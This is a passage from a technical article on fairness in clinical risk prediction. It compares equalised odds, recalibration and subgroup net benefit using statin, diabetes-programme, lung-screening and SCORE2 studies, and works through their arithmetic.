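A model can also satisfy the penalty by giving everyone nearly the same score. With the strongest penalties, the scores in Pfohl and colleagues' study clustered around the average risk of about 11%. If every score were exactly 11%, everyone would be treated at a 7.5% threshold and no one at a 20% threshold, and both rules would trivially satisfy equalised odds.

Bunching the scores does not have to change the order of the patients, so much of the information remains. To measure what is left, Pfohl and colleagues defined calibrated net benefit. Let c(s) be the share of patients with score s who go on to have an event. The clinic finds c⁻¹(t), the score at which the observed risk equals t, and treats people above that score instead of those whose score is at least t. Calibrated net benefit is the net benefit of this corrected rule.

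One of the team's simulations shows how far miscalibration can move the cut-off. They set the right threshold at a true risk of 20% and gave three groups identical scores but different true risks. The correct cut-off is a score of 20% in the calibrated group, 45% in a group whose scores are too high (true risk s², where s is the score), and 11% in a group whose scores are too low (true risk 2s − s²).

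Comparing the two measures separates the net benefit lost because the model's scale is wrong, which correcting the cut-off can restore, from the loss that remains because the model is worse at telling patients apart. With strong equalised odds penalties, the wrong scale generally caused more of the loss, and at a threshold of 7.5% correcting the cut-off recovered most of it. But the correction also made error rates vary between groups about as much as in the ordinary model, or more, so a clinic could not have both the restored benefit and equal error rates.

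### Recalibration or equalised odds

Members of the same Stanford team had already compared equalised odds with a simpler remedy, recalibration, for the same decision. They used data from six long-running heart studies in which researchers had directly measured the risk factors of 25,619 people, and divided these people into four groups: Black women, Black men, other women and other men. They trained an ordinary model, then recalibrated it by fitting a curve in each group to convert predicted risks into observed ones. They also trained models with a penalty on differences between the groups' error rates at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds. They then worked out the actual risk of patients whose score was exactly at each threshold.

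| | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% (95% interval) | Actual risk at a score of 20% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.3% (5.6% to 6.9%) | 19.4% (17.7% to 21.3%) |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% (6.9% to 8.2%) | 20.0% (18.4% to 21.9%) |
| Equalised odds | 4.2% (2.8% to 5.0%) | 43.6% (32.9% to 53.5%) |

A doctor who followed the guideline using the equalised odds model would start statins at an actual risk of 4.2% and treat as high-risk only people whose actual risk was above 43.6%. The model's scores had bunched towards the middle, as they later did in the insurance data. The area under the ROC curve was almost the same as the ordinary model's (0.822 compared with 0.827), so a hospital that checked only ranking and error rates would have approved the equalised odds model.

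The error in the scale matters more at the upper threshold, where it is larger, because the loss grows with the square of the error, as in the heart and cancer models that Coots and colleagues studied. Suppose 3% of patients fall in each percentage point of risk around 7.5%, but only 0.5% in each point between 20% and 44%. Acting at 4.2% instead of 7.5% then loses the equivalent of 16 cases per 10,000 patients, and acting at 43.6% instead of 20% loses about 139.

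Recalibration brought each group's actual risk closer to 7.5% at that threshold, but it widened the differences in missed cases. The standard deviation of the false negative rate across the four groups rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. Someone auditing for equal opportunity would have judged the recalibrated model worse.

Recalibration also has limits, because correcting each group separately can be worse than no correction when there is little data. For Black men, a score of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after it, with an interval from 19% to 40%. The researchers had set aside only 2,562 people for fitting the curves, divided among four groups, and few of them were at high risk.

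### Levelling down

In the opening example's levelling-down case, the clinic raises group A's threshold until the rule finds only 60% of that group's sick patients, the same share as in group B. This means withdrawing the intervention from 200 patients in group A, 40 of whom are ill.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 400 | 200 | 125 |
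| Cases found | 160 | 120 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 84% | 88.5% |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.019 |

The rule now satisfies equalised odds exactly, and the accuracy gap has shrunk from 16.5 to 4.5 points. But the patients who lost the intervention had a 20% chance of being ill, twice the threshold, and the rule now gives group A no more benefit than treating everyone would.

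In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell use the term "levelling down" both for bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-off and for making every group worse off. Strong penalties in the statin study did the latter. Mittelstadt and his co-authors trace the problem to how researchers measure fairness. If the only measure is the difference between groups, harming one group counts as much as helping the other. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because researchers treat equality as the sole aim without having argued for it, although the original purpose was to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

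They criticise fairness researchers for not doing the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down, and propose assessing harms to people instead. They don't claim that levelling down is always wrong. Moving scarce places from group A to group B, a possible defence of levelling down, would not justify it in this example. Group B has only 20 undetected cases, so even if the 200 freed places found all of them, the clinic would still miss 20 more cases than before.

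Equality can also matter for reasons that net benefit leaves out. Patients in group B may trust a hospital less if it misses more of their illnesses, and some may stop attending. A framework based on harms can count this harm, but that would require evidence that it happens and that lowering standards for group A would prevent it. Closing the gap this way seems unlikely to reassure many patients in group B.

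### Assumptions behind the statin result

Pfohl and colleagues restricted their conclusion to cases where the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group. A model calibrated to inaccurate records reproduces their errors. The records came from insurance claims, and 82% of patients had no complete ten-year outcome because they had left the insurer, died or started a statin. The team gave extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes, each of whom stood in for five or six people on average. This works only if the recorded information explains whose outcomes are missing. It may not, because doctors prescribe statins partly on the basis of cholesterol levels, and the models' data showed only whether a laboratory result was normal.

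The conclusion also assumes that everyone above the threshold can get the treatment, which is reasonable for statins. But when a programme has a fixed number of places, groups can lose different amounts of benefit even if the risks are perfectly calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that hospitals involve patients and other affected people in deciding how to allocate the places.

A single threshold further requires that the drug works equally well in every group. The figure of 27.5% comes from three numbers. Average LDL cholesterol was 3.01 mmol/L, a moderate dose lowers it by 43%, and each reduction of 1 mmol/L cuts risk by 22%. Therefore

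r = 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(3.01 × 0.43) = 0.275.

If average cholesterol differed between groups, the same calculation would give them different thresholds. In a group averaging 3.5 mmol/L, a statin would cut risk by 31%, and the threshold equivalent to 7.5% would be 6.6%. In a group averaging 2.5 mmol/L, it would cut risk by 23%, and the threshold would be 8.8%. Such differences in risk reduction justify different thresholds, but they are unrelated to error rates, so equalising sensitivity would produce the right thresholds only by coincidence.

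Finally, calibrated net benefit can't show what a better model would achieve. A model may be calibrated in a group and still predict poorly there, as in the earlier case of the missing blood test. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend building models that are calibrated and predict the outcome well in every group.

### Fairness tests of the PREVENT equations

Recent fairness studies of PREVENT have looked at how it ranks patients. Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026), used the records of 554,675 Americans. They argued that ranking patients correctly within a group is not enough when doctors apply the same threshold to everybody, and proposed measures that also compare each group's members with people outside it. Within racial groups PREVENT ranked patients about equally well. With the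 wider comparisons, Asian patients stood apart, but the direction depended on the measure:

| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by time to event, within the group | 0.769 | 0.777 | 0.776 |
| Ranking by time to event, wider comparison | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.767 |
| Ranking by event or no event, within the group | 0.785 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| Ranking by event or no event, wider comparison | 0.710 | 0.790 | 0.789 |

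The same equations perform best for Asian patients on the measure in the second row and worst for them on the measure in the fourth. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show differences between groups on these wider measures, because ranking a sick person from a high-risk group above a healthy person from a low-risk group is easier than ranking a sick person from a low-risk group above a healthy person from a high-risk group. The results are therefore weak evidence of unfairness in either direction.

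*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) applies a similar test to men and women. PREVENT ranked risk more accurately among women than among men (0.825 compared with 0.745). The two figures for comparisons across the sexes differed by 0.06, a gap the paper does not treat as substantial. Neither study measured error rates or net benefit at the new 5% threshold.

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, applied both guidelines to 24,199 participants in a national survey to see who gains and loses a recommendation. They counted people who were taking a statin or would qualify for one.

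| Change in share of adults aged 30–79 | Statin recommended (old 7.5%, new 5%) | Including those for whom a statin is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |

About 3.0 million fewer adults qualify under the firmer recommendation. The new equations alone would have removed 10.4 million, but the lower threshold brought back 7.4 million. The wider criteria add 20.8 million, mostly through 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar estimate of nearly 25 million, from a study that counted only untreated adults.

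Black adults lose most in the first column and gain least in the second. Diao and colleagues attribute this to the removal of race, which had raised Black patients' risk estimates in the old equations. They worry that the change will widen existing gaps, since Black adults have higher cardiovascular mortality and are less likely to receive a statin when they qualify. In Tennessee, Wright and colleagues found that PREVENT with a 3% threshold made 33% more White patients and 5% fewer Black patients eligible than the old rule did.

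Whether these changes harm anyone depends on calibration near the threshold, and the evidence on calibration is mixed. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* compared the old equations with PREVENT in 298,276 patients and found that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT was close to correct. But Wright and colleagues cite a test in another cohort in which PREVENT underestimated risk in White, Black and Hispanic people. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* reports that PREVENT generally overestimated risk in Asian adults and underestimated it in Pacific Islander and White adults.

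If PREVENT underestimates risk for the 4.3% of Black adults who lost a recommendation, and their true risk averages 6.5%, treating 1,000 of them would prevent about 18 events in ten years, given Pfohl and colleagues' drug effect. The 5% threshold implies that the harm of treating them is equivalent to 14 events. Among roughly 19 million Black adults of these ages, withholding the drug from this 4.3% would therefore do net harm equivalent to about 3,400 events. If their true risk is instead below 5%, as PREVENT estimates, they are better off without the drug.

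## Diabetes prevention and lung screening in Britain: net benefit adjusted for disease burden

Pfohl and colleagues used net benefit to compare several models on the same patients. Comparing different groups of patients is harder, because treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though leaving people untreated does more harm where the disease is common. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by proposing the subgroup net benefit (sNB), in which each group's baseline is its own burden of disease.

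The measure was tested on two kinds of model built from UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. One kind selected people for a diabetes prevention programme and the other for lung cancer scans. Both benefited every group, and the group with the most disease gained most. Almost any useful model will do the same, so this result is not very impressive. The measure is more useful when places are scarce and a health service has to decide who goes without.

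### Putting the burden of disease back

The derivation of net benefit began with a rule's total utility, where a, b, c and d are the values of a true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. The number of sick patients is πN, so FN = πN − TP, and in the same way TN = (1 − π)N − FP. Substituting these gives a utility per patient of

d − (d − c)π + (a − c) × (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))/N.

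Ordinary net benefit drops the first two terms and divides the rest by a − c. The dropped terms don't depend on the rule, so leaving them out never changes which of two rules is better for a group. But they do depend on prevalence, which differs between groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues keep them, and choose the scale so that an untreated person without the disease counts as 1 and an untreated person with it counts as 0. With d = 1 and c = 0, the formula becomes

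sNB = 1 − π + λ × (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))/N, where λ = (a − c)/(d − c).

If nobody is treated, sNB is 1 − π, the share of the group without the disease. (With λ = 1 and t = 50%, sNB equals accuracy.)

The weight λ measures how much treatment makes up for having the disease. At λ = 1 a treated patient is as well off as someone who never had it, and at λ = 0 treatment has no benefit. Suppose that 40% of people with lung cancer would die of it without screening, and 32% if a scan caught it early. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, c = 0.60, a = 0.68 and d = 1, so λ = 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. This is the relative risk reduction, which clinical trials report. When the aim is to prevent the disease itself, λ is the share of cases that treatment prevents. The method assumes that treatment improves everything else that matters to patients by the same proportion on average.

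A population's sNB is the average of its groups' values, weighted by their size. Write B for TP − FP × t/(1 − t) in each group, using that group's own threshold, and N for N₁ + N₂. Then

(N₁ × sNB₁ + N₂ × sNB₂)/N = 1 − (N₁π₁ + N₂π₂)/N + (λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)/N.

The first fraction on the right is the prevalence in the whole population and the second is the total benefit of treatment per person, so the right side is the population's sNB. (A middle line in the preprint also multiplies each B by the size of its group, which would be correct only if TP and FP were proportions.) The average is meaningful only if untreated disease is equally bad in both groups. Otherwise, the pooled figure can make the wrong policy look better, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*.

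In the opening example, with λ = 0.5, the scores are:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.150 |
| The rule | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.093 |
| Everybody treated | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.067 |
| A perfect rule | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.075 |

Group A is worse off than B on sNB throughout because it has four times as much disease, although its much higher ordinary net benefit made it look better served. The rule narrows the gap in sNB. Treating everybody narrows it further, but would leave both groups worse off than under the rule, and B worse off than with no treatment. Judging policies by the gap in sNB could therefore lead to levelling down, as with gaps in sensitivity.

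### Referring people to a diabetes programme

In the first study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used data on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. Doctors could refer people at high risk to a programme that helps them change their diet and exercise more. They set the risk threshold for referral at 15%, based on how British clinics use an existing diabetes score. At that threshold, one future case counts as much as about 5.7 needless referrals. They took λ = 0.58 from the results of one such programme.

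The results are in true negatives per 10,000 people. On this scale, a gain of 10 is as good for a group as 10 fewer people in every 10,000 developing diabetes. The table shows the results for a model that includes ethnicity. Its last row gives each group's gain divided by λπ, the most that a perfect rule could add.

| | Asian | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,303 | 7,476 | 8,363 | 450,214 |
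| Developed diabetes | 6.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| sNB with nobody referred | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,679 | 9,801 |
| sNB with the model | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,690 | 9,808 |
| Gain | 55 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Share of the possible gain | 15% | 10% | 6% | 6% |

The gap between the White and Asian groups narrowed by 48, from 421 to 373 (95% interval for the narrowing, 32 to 66). Part of the reason is that the Asian group had more cases to prevent. The model also captured a larger share of the possible gain in that group, probably because more of the people who went on to develop diabetes had risks above 15%.

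Even with a perfect model, the programme would prevent only 58% of cases in each group, so about two-fifths of the original gap would remain and the Asian group would still be about 177 behind. Closing the rest would require a more effective programme or changes that make diabetes less common in the first place.

Leaving ethnicity out of the model reduced the Asian group's gain by 32 (16 to 49), or more than half. The model without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and so missed more of their future cases. In the units that Coots and colleagues used for heart disease and cancer, this loss is about 47 per 10,000. That is much larger than the most any racial group in their study gained from adding race when treatment was not rationed, which was 17. The underestimate probably arose because the model was fitted mainly to White people, who made up 94% of the cohort, so its baseline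 risk was far too low for a group with three times the rate of diabetes.

The team also built a separate model for each ethnic group. Training on 7,476 Black people alone would have made the predictions unstable, so they included other people in that group's training data, giving more weight to those whose age, health and circumstances resembled those of the Black participants. The separate models did about as well as the much simpler single model that included ethnicity. XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, did no better than ordinary regression.

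For comparison, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered a "purely fair" policy, in which the programme takes a random 5% of people. Everyone has the same chance of a place, so the policy satisfies equalised odds. It also harms every group, because even among Asian people only 6.2% would develop diabetes, far below the 15% at which a referral becomes worthwhile. The White group loses more than the Asian group, so the gap narrows. The reported narrowing of 25 is consistent with λ = 1. With λ = 0.58, the Asian group would lose about 30 and the White group about 44, so the gap would narrow by 14.

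### Scanning for lung cancer

The second study covered 480,488 people and predicted lung cancer within six years. People with a predicted risk of 1.5% or more would have a CT scan. Some screening programmes in Britain and the United States use this threshold. It means that one missed cancer counts as much as about 66 needless scans. The team set λ at 0.20, a review's estimate of how much screening reduces deaths from lung cancer.

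Screening programmes in Britain have concentrated on deprived areas, so the team divided people into fifths by the Townsend score, a measure of deprivation. The table shows results for the model that includes this score. For the middle three groups, the values without screening come from the published numbers of cancers.

| | Least deprived | Second | Third | Fourth | Most deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
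| Current smokers | 6% | 7% | 9% | 12% | 19% |
| Lung cancers within six years | 236 | 289 | 299 | 393 | 644 |
| sNB with no screening | 9,975 | 9,970 | 9,969 | 9,959 | 9,933 |
| sNB with the model | 9,976 | 9,971 | 9,970 | 9,961 | 9,938 |

The most deprived fifth gained 5.0 (95% interval 4.2 to 5.8) and the next fifth 2.1 (1.6 to 2.6). The gap between the most and least deprived narrowed from 42 to 38. These gains are much smaller than those in the diabetes study because lung cancer is rarer and screening prevents only a fifth of the deaths. For the most deprived fifth, the model still achieved 37% of the gain possible with a perfect rule, a larger share than for any group in the diabetes study.

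Leaving the deprivation score out of the lung screening model made no meaningful difference. The model already included whether people smoked, how much they had smoked and whether they had chronic lung disease, which probably account for most of the extra risk in deprived areas. The diabetes model had no such substitute for ethnicity, although it included weight, waist size, blood pressure and family history.

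### When there are too few scans

Helping the worst-off group can conflict with helping the population as a whole only when places are limited. Without a limit, a health service can use the best available model and threshold in each group. This also makes the population's sNB as high as it can be, because it is the average of the groups' sNBs.

One aim is to maximise the population's sNB. If the risks are calibrated and treatment works equally well in all groups, the best policy is to raise the threshold for everybody until the number of people above it matches the number of scans available. Another aim, called maximin, is to make the lowest group sNB as high as possible. That can mean keeping the threshold at 1.5% in the most deprived group and raising it further for everyone else.

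In this invented example, a programme has 100 places, with t = 10% and λ = 0.5. Groups E and F have 1,000 people each. Everyone in E has a 20% risk. In F, 100 people have a 60% risk and 900 have a 2% risk.

| Places for E and F | sNB in E | sNB in F | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.803 | 0.936 | 0.869 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.806 | 0.922 | 0.864 |

All three policies lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one aim without doing worse on the other. A policy that gives 50 places to E and leaves the rest empty is not on the front, because filling the empty places with F's high-risk patients would help F without harming E. The front rules out such wasteful policies, but choosing among the rest takes a judgement about priorities. Here, moving a place from F to E adds a fifth as much benefit in E as it removes from F.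 Someone who favours the last row must therefore believe that helping E is at least five times as important as helping F by the same amount. A maximin rule would choose the last row even if F lost a thousand times as much benefit as E gained.

At the 1.5% threshold, the lung model selected 4.8% of people for a scan. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also calculated the front for programmes that could scan only 3% or 1% of people, allowing a different threshold for the most deprived fifth. With a 3% cap, moving from one end of the front to the other changed sNB by 0.8 per 10,000 in the whole population and by 4.2 per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth. With a 1% cap, the changes were 0.7 and 2.8.

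The team describe the differences in overall benefit as very small, but favouring deprived areas lowers the population's sNB by 0.8 per 10,000, which is around two-fifths of the roughly 2 per 10,000 that screening without a cap adds. That fall already includes the deprived group's gain. The group is a fifth of the population, so its gain of 4.2 adds 0.84 to the average. For the average still to fall by 0.8, the other four-fifths would have to lose a mean of about 2.1, or nearly two units in total for every unit that the most deprived gain.

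That loss of 2.1 per 10,000 is impossible, because the same four-fifths gain only about 1.3 per 10,000 from screening even without a cap. The published figures for the front and for the uncapped programme are therefore inconsistent, and the size of the trade-off remains uncertain. Its direction is clear, because scanning people at lower risk in place of people at higher risk must reduce the total benefit. The trade-off may be small, since the most deprived fifth has 35% of the lung cancers and would get many of the scans under a single threshold anyway.

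Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that a health service can also avoid the choice by paying for more scans. Raising the cap from 3% to 4.8% would have required about 8,600 more scans in this cohort.

### Polar and non-polar decisions

Whether unequal treatment is unfair depends partly on what patients want from a prediction. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use a distinction, which they credit to Paulus and Kent, between polar and non-polar decisions. In a polar decision, everyone wants the same answer, whereas in a non-polar decision, a patient can lose from a prediction that is too high or too low.

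*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) bases a set of guidelines on this distinction. Its example of a non-polar decision is whether to biopsy a man's prostate after a raised PSA result, where he mainly wants an accurate prediction. Its polar examples include priority for organ transplants and for scarce antiviral drugs during the Covid pandemic. A patient waiting for a kidney wants a score that puts him near the top of the list, whether or not it is accurate. In other polar decisions, such as commitment to a psychiatric hospital, most patients would want a low score.

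An expert panel voted on the guidelines over five rounds and kept 31 items, each supported by at least three-quarters of its members. For non-polar decisions, the panel mainly required that the model be accurate in every group. For polar ones, it considered accuracy insufficient, because using the most accurate model may produce the most benefit from a limited supply without distributing it fairly. The panel didn't agree on a formula for a fair share. It recommended consulting the people affected, explaining the policy, keeping it open to revision and allowing appeals. Paulus and Kent helped write the guidelines, so the guidelines aren't independent support for the distinction between polar and non-polar decisions.

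The distinction helps explain why equal opportunity fits some medical decisions better than others. It suits lending, where every applicant wants the loan, better than biopsies, which many patients are better off without. When a programme has limited places and every candidate would benefit, equal opportunity means that people who will become ill have the same chance of a place whatever their group, which is at least a recognisable idea of fairness.

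Equal sensitivity can still mean that a programme reaches far fewer future cases. In the example of groups E and F, it would require giving about 88 of the 100 places to E. The programme would then reach about 9% of future cases in each group, or 25 people in total, compared with 60 if all the places went to F.

A decision can become polar when capacity is limited, even if the model stays the same. If scans are unlimited, someone with a 1% risk of lung cancer is better off without one and so has no complaint. If the programme can scan only 3% of people, someone with a 2% risk may be refused a scan that would do them good. The health service should then explain to them why others came first, and a calibrated risk is only part of that explanation.

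The diabetes programme may already be polar, although Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues treated 15% as the best threshold for patients. At that risk, a programme that prevents 58% of cases lowers a person's chance of diabetes by 8.7 percentage points. If patients at 15% are indifferent, attending must be as bad for them as an 8.7% chance of developing diabetes, which is hard to believe of advice about food and exercise. The threshold more likely reflects what the health service can afford, in which case many people below it would like a place and would benefit from one. By the same calculation, a lung scan would be as bad as a 0.3% chance of lung cancer, which is more plausible because a false alarm can lead to further scans and a biopsy.

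The results also depend on the threshold. At 15%, referring everybody would do harm in all four ethnic groups. At 5%, referring every Asian person in the study would be better than referring none.

### Why almost any useful model narrows the gap

In a late 2025 paper in *Epidemiology*, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers report sNB routinely. Most of the score, however, does not depend on the model. In the lung study, every group scored above 99% with no screening. In the diabetes study, the Asian group scored 9,380 with no programme and 9,435 with the better model, both well below the White group's 9,801.

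Subtracting the starting value removes the problem but leaves λ times the ordinary net benefit within the group. Within one group, sNB therefore always ranks models in the same order as ordinary net benefit. It also shows where each group started and whether the policy brought the groups closer together.

That second piece of information is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears. If a rule achieves a share e of the possible benefit in a group, the group's gain is λ × e × π. When a rule works equally well for everyone, a group with three times the disease gains three times as much, and it can still gain more when the rule works less well for it. Suppose a diabetes model achieved 10% of the possible benefit for White people but only 5% for Asian people. With the prevalence and λ in the study, the White group would gain about 12 and the Asian group about 18. The gap would narrow by 6, so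 the model would be counted as a success in a report on health inequality, even though it worked half as well for Asian people.

The share of possible benefit shows this fault directly and needs no value for λ. It could also serve as a minimum standard. Matos and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for acceptable performance in every group instead of parity between groups. A minimum sNB wouldn't ensure this, because a useless model could pass in a group with little disease, and a perfect model might fail in a group with a lot of disease.

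Maximin has a related weakness, which is that it gives priority to the group with the lowest score, usually the one with the greatest burden of one particular disease. That group may be healthier than others in most respects, and a different group may come first when the health service plans its next screening programme. To help the people with the worst overall health, the service would have to consider more than one disease.

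### Assumed values for λ and the threshold

Every gain in sNB is proportional to λ, so if the diabetes programme prevented 29% of cases in practice instead of 58%, the gap would narrow by 24 instead of 48. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say that it is relatively simple to choose reasonable values of λ and t, and that researchers can explore a range. But the two values depend on each other. If the programme were half as effective and just as much trouble to attend, the odds at the threshold would double, raising the threshold from 15% to 26%. Anyone who lowers λ but keeps t at 15% is therefore assuming that a less effective programme is also less of a burden.

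Using the relative risk reduction as λ also leaves out the burden on people who would have developed diabetes, since they have to attend the programme too. If the burden is the same for everyone, λ should be 0.58 × (1 − 0.15), or 0.49, and the Asian group's gain would be 47 instead of 55. Pfohl and colleagues' formula for statins includes this correction. The correction barely changes the results for the lung scans because the threshold is so low.

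The formula allows a different λ and t for each group, but both studies used the same values for everyone. If the diabetes programme were less useful to Asian people, for instance because its advice on diet ignored what they usually eat, their λ would be lower and the estimated narrowing of 48 would be too large. Trials would need to report results by ethnic group to settle this.

### Small groups and an unusual cohort

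Even in a cohort of nearly half a million, the smaller ethnic groups had few cases: 640 among Asian people, 320 among Black people and 270 in the "Other" group. These small numbers are why the interval for the narrowing of the gap runs from 32 to 66. The groups soon become too small to divide further. For example, the most deprived fifth included 4,967 Black people, of whom only about 33 would have had lung cancer at that fifth's average rate. Wang and colleagues report that Vickers and his co-authors would want compelling evidence before drawing different conclusions for different subgroups, partly because subgroup data are often so limited.

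*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for researchers, adds that the data should represent the range of people on whom doctors will use the model. UK Biobank does not meet this standard. On the Townsend scale, zero is roughly the national average and negative scores mean less deprivation. The median score in the lung study was −2.14, and even the second most deprived fifth of participants had a median of −0.17, so they lived in fairly average areas. The gap between the most and least deprived people in the country may well be wider than the 42 per 10,000 in the study.

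The same may be true of diabetes. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite evidence that type 2 diabetes is three to five times as common in Britain's minority ethnic communities. In the cohort, new cases were 1.6 to 3.1 times as common in minority ethnic groups as among White people. The first figure counts existing cases and the second counts new ones, but the difference suggests that the volunteers were healthier than the communities they came from. Undiagnosed diabetes would have a similar effect, because a group whose cases doctors often miss would appear healthier than it is.

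A health service could correct the starting values by replacing the cohort's prevalence with national figures for each group. The gains are harder to correct, because sensitivity and the false positive rate also depend on how risk is spread within each group. To measure those rates, the service would need to test the model on its own patients, which neither study did. Both studies trained and tested their regression models on the same cohort, with a statistical correction for the optimistic results this tends to produce.

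## Heart risk in men and women: when net benefits cannot be added

Most published decision curves pool all of a study's patients. If treatment helps one group more than another, the pooled curve can favour a policy that leaves patients worse off on average. Wang and colleagues used SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, to illustrate the problem. At a 3% threshold, pooled net benefit was slightly higher with SCORE2 than with treating everyone, but among men it was lower. Whether SCORE2 is still the better single policy depends on how much more statins help men than women, and on the trial evidence the team used, it is better by a small margin.

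### SCORE2 at a 3% threshold

SCORE2 estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease. Its developers used 45 studies that followed 677,684 Europeans aged 40 to 69, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. Wang and colleagues imagined a doctor who prescribes a cholesterol-lowering drug, usually a statin, when this risk is 3% or higher. At that threshold, one missed event counts as much as about 32 needless prescriptions.

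The net benefits come from *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, in which Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) tested SCORE2 on the health records of people in England aged 40 and over. The pooled column assumes equal numbers of men and women, and the event rates in the first row were calculated from the net benefit of treating everyone.

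| | Men | Women | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event within ten years | 8.9% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Net benefit of SCORE2 | 0.05885 | 0.03235 | 0.04560 |
| Net benefit of treating all | 0.06045 | 0.02891 | 0.04468 |
| Difference | −0.00160 | +0.00345 | +0.00092 |

The negative figure for men means, by Hoessly's test, that more than 3% of the men whom SCORE2 put below the threshold later had an event. Wang and colleagues chose 3% because it produces opposite signs for men and women, and they warn against treating the result as advice about who should take statins.

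### What one unit of net benefit is worth

The derivation of net benefit ended by dividing by a − c, the value of treating a true case, so that one case found would count as one unit. Kerr and colleagues remark that this unit makes net benefit hard to interpret. Within one group, dividing two policies' results by the same number doesn't change which is larger. But a − c may differ between groups, so the division can change which group's result is larger.

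Write k for a − c, and ΔNB and ΔU for the differences in net benefit and in average utility between two policies. Undoing the division gives, for group 1,

ΔU₁ = k₁ × ΔNB₁,

and likewise for group 2. Suppose the groups have n₁ and n₂ patients, N in total, and share a threshold. Pooled net benefit adds up everyone's true positives and weighted false positives and divides by N, so

pooled ΔNB = (n₁ × ΔNB₁ + n₂ × ΔNB₂)/N.

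Average utility over the same patients is

pooled ΔU = (n₁ × k₁ × ΔNB₁ + n₂ × k₂ × ΔNB₂)/N.

Pooled net benefit therefore weights each group by its size, while pooled utility weights it by size times a − c. If k is the same in both groups, the two measures always favour the same policy. If k differs, and one group gains from the model while the other loses, they can favour different ones. (Subgroup net benefit has the same problem when d − c differs.)

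A shared threshold doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the ratio of d − b to a − c. A treatment that raises a sick patient's quality of life by 60 points and lowers a healthy patient's by 4 has the same threshold as one that raises the sick patient's by 45 and lowers the healthy patient's by 3.

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the threshold odds as the exchange rate. Wang and colleagues extend the comparison to an importer who loses $240,000 in March and makes $250,000 in June, for a profit of $10,000. But gold cost about $92 a gram in March and $108 in June, so the loss was worth roughly 2,600 grams of gold and the gain only 2,300. Even if euros are converted to dollars correctly each month, a dollar in March isn't worth the same as a dollar in June.

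### An example with quality-of-life scores

Wang and colleagues constructed two groups of 100,000 people, with half of each group ill. The model's specificity is 98% in both groups, but its sensitivity differs. Treatment helps the sick more in group 1, but needless treatment also does slightly more harm there, so the threshold is 1/16 (6.25%) in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
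| Quality of life: true positive (a) | 94 | 79 |
| False positive (b) | 96 | 97 |
| False negative (c) | 34 | 34 |
| True negative (d) | 100 | 100 |
| a − c | 60 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.4493 | 0.4893 |
| Net benefit of treating all | 0.4667 | 0.4667 |
| Average quality of life with the model | 93.96 | 89.02 |
| Average quality of life, treating all | 95.00 | 88.00 |

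Pooled net benefit is higher for the model (0.4693) than for treating everyone (0.4667), but total utility is slightly higher for treating everyone (183 against 182.98). These utility totals add the two groups' averages, so the average per person is half as large. Compared with treating everyone, the model lowers net benefit by 0.0173 in group 1 and raises it by 0.0227 in group 2. A unit of net benefit is worth 60 points of quality of life in group 1 and 45 in group 2, so group 1 loses 1.04 points and group 2 gains 1.02.

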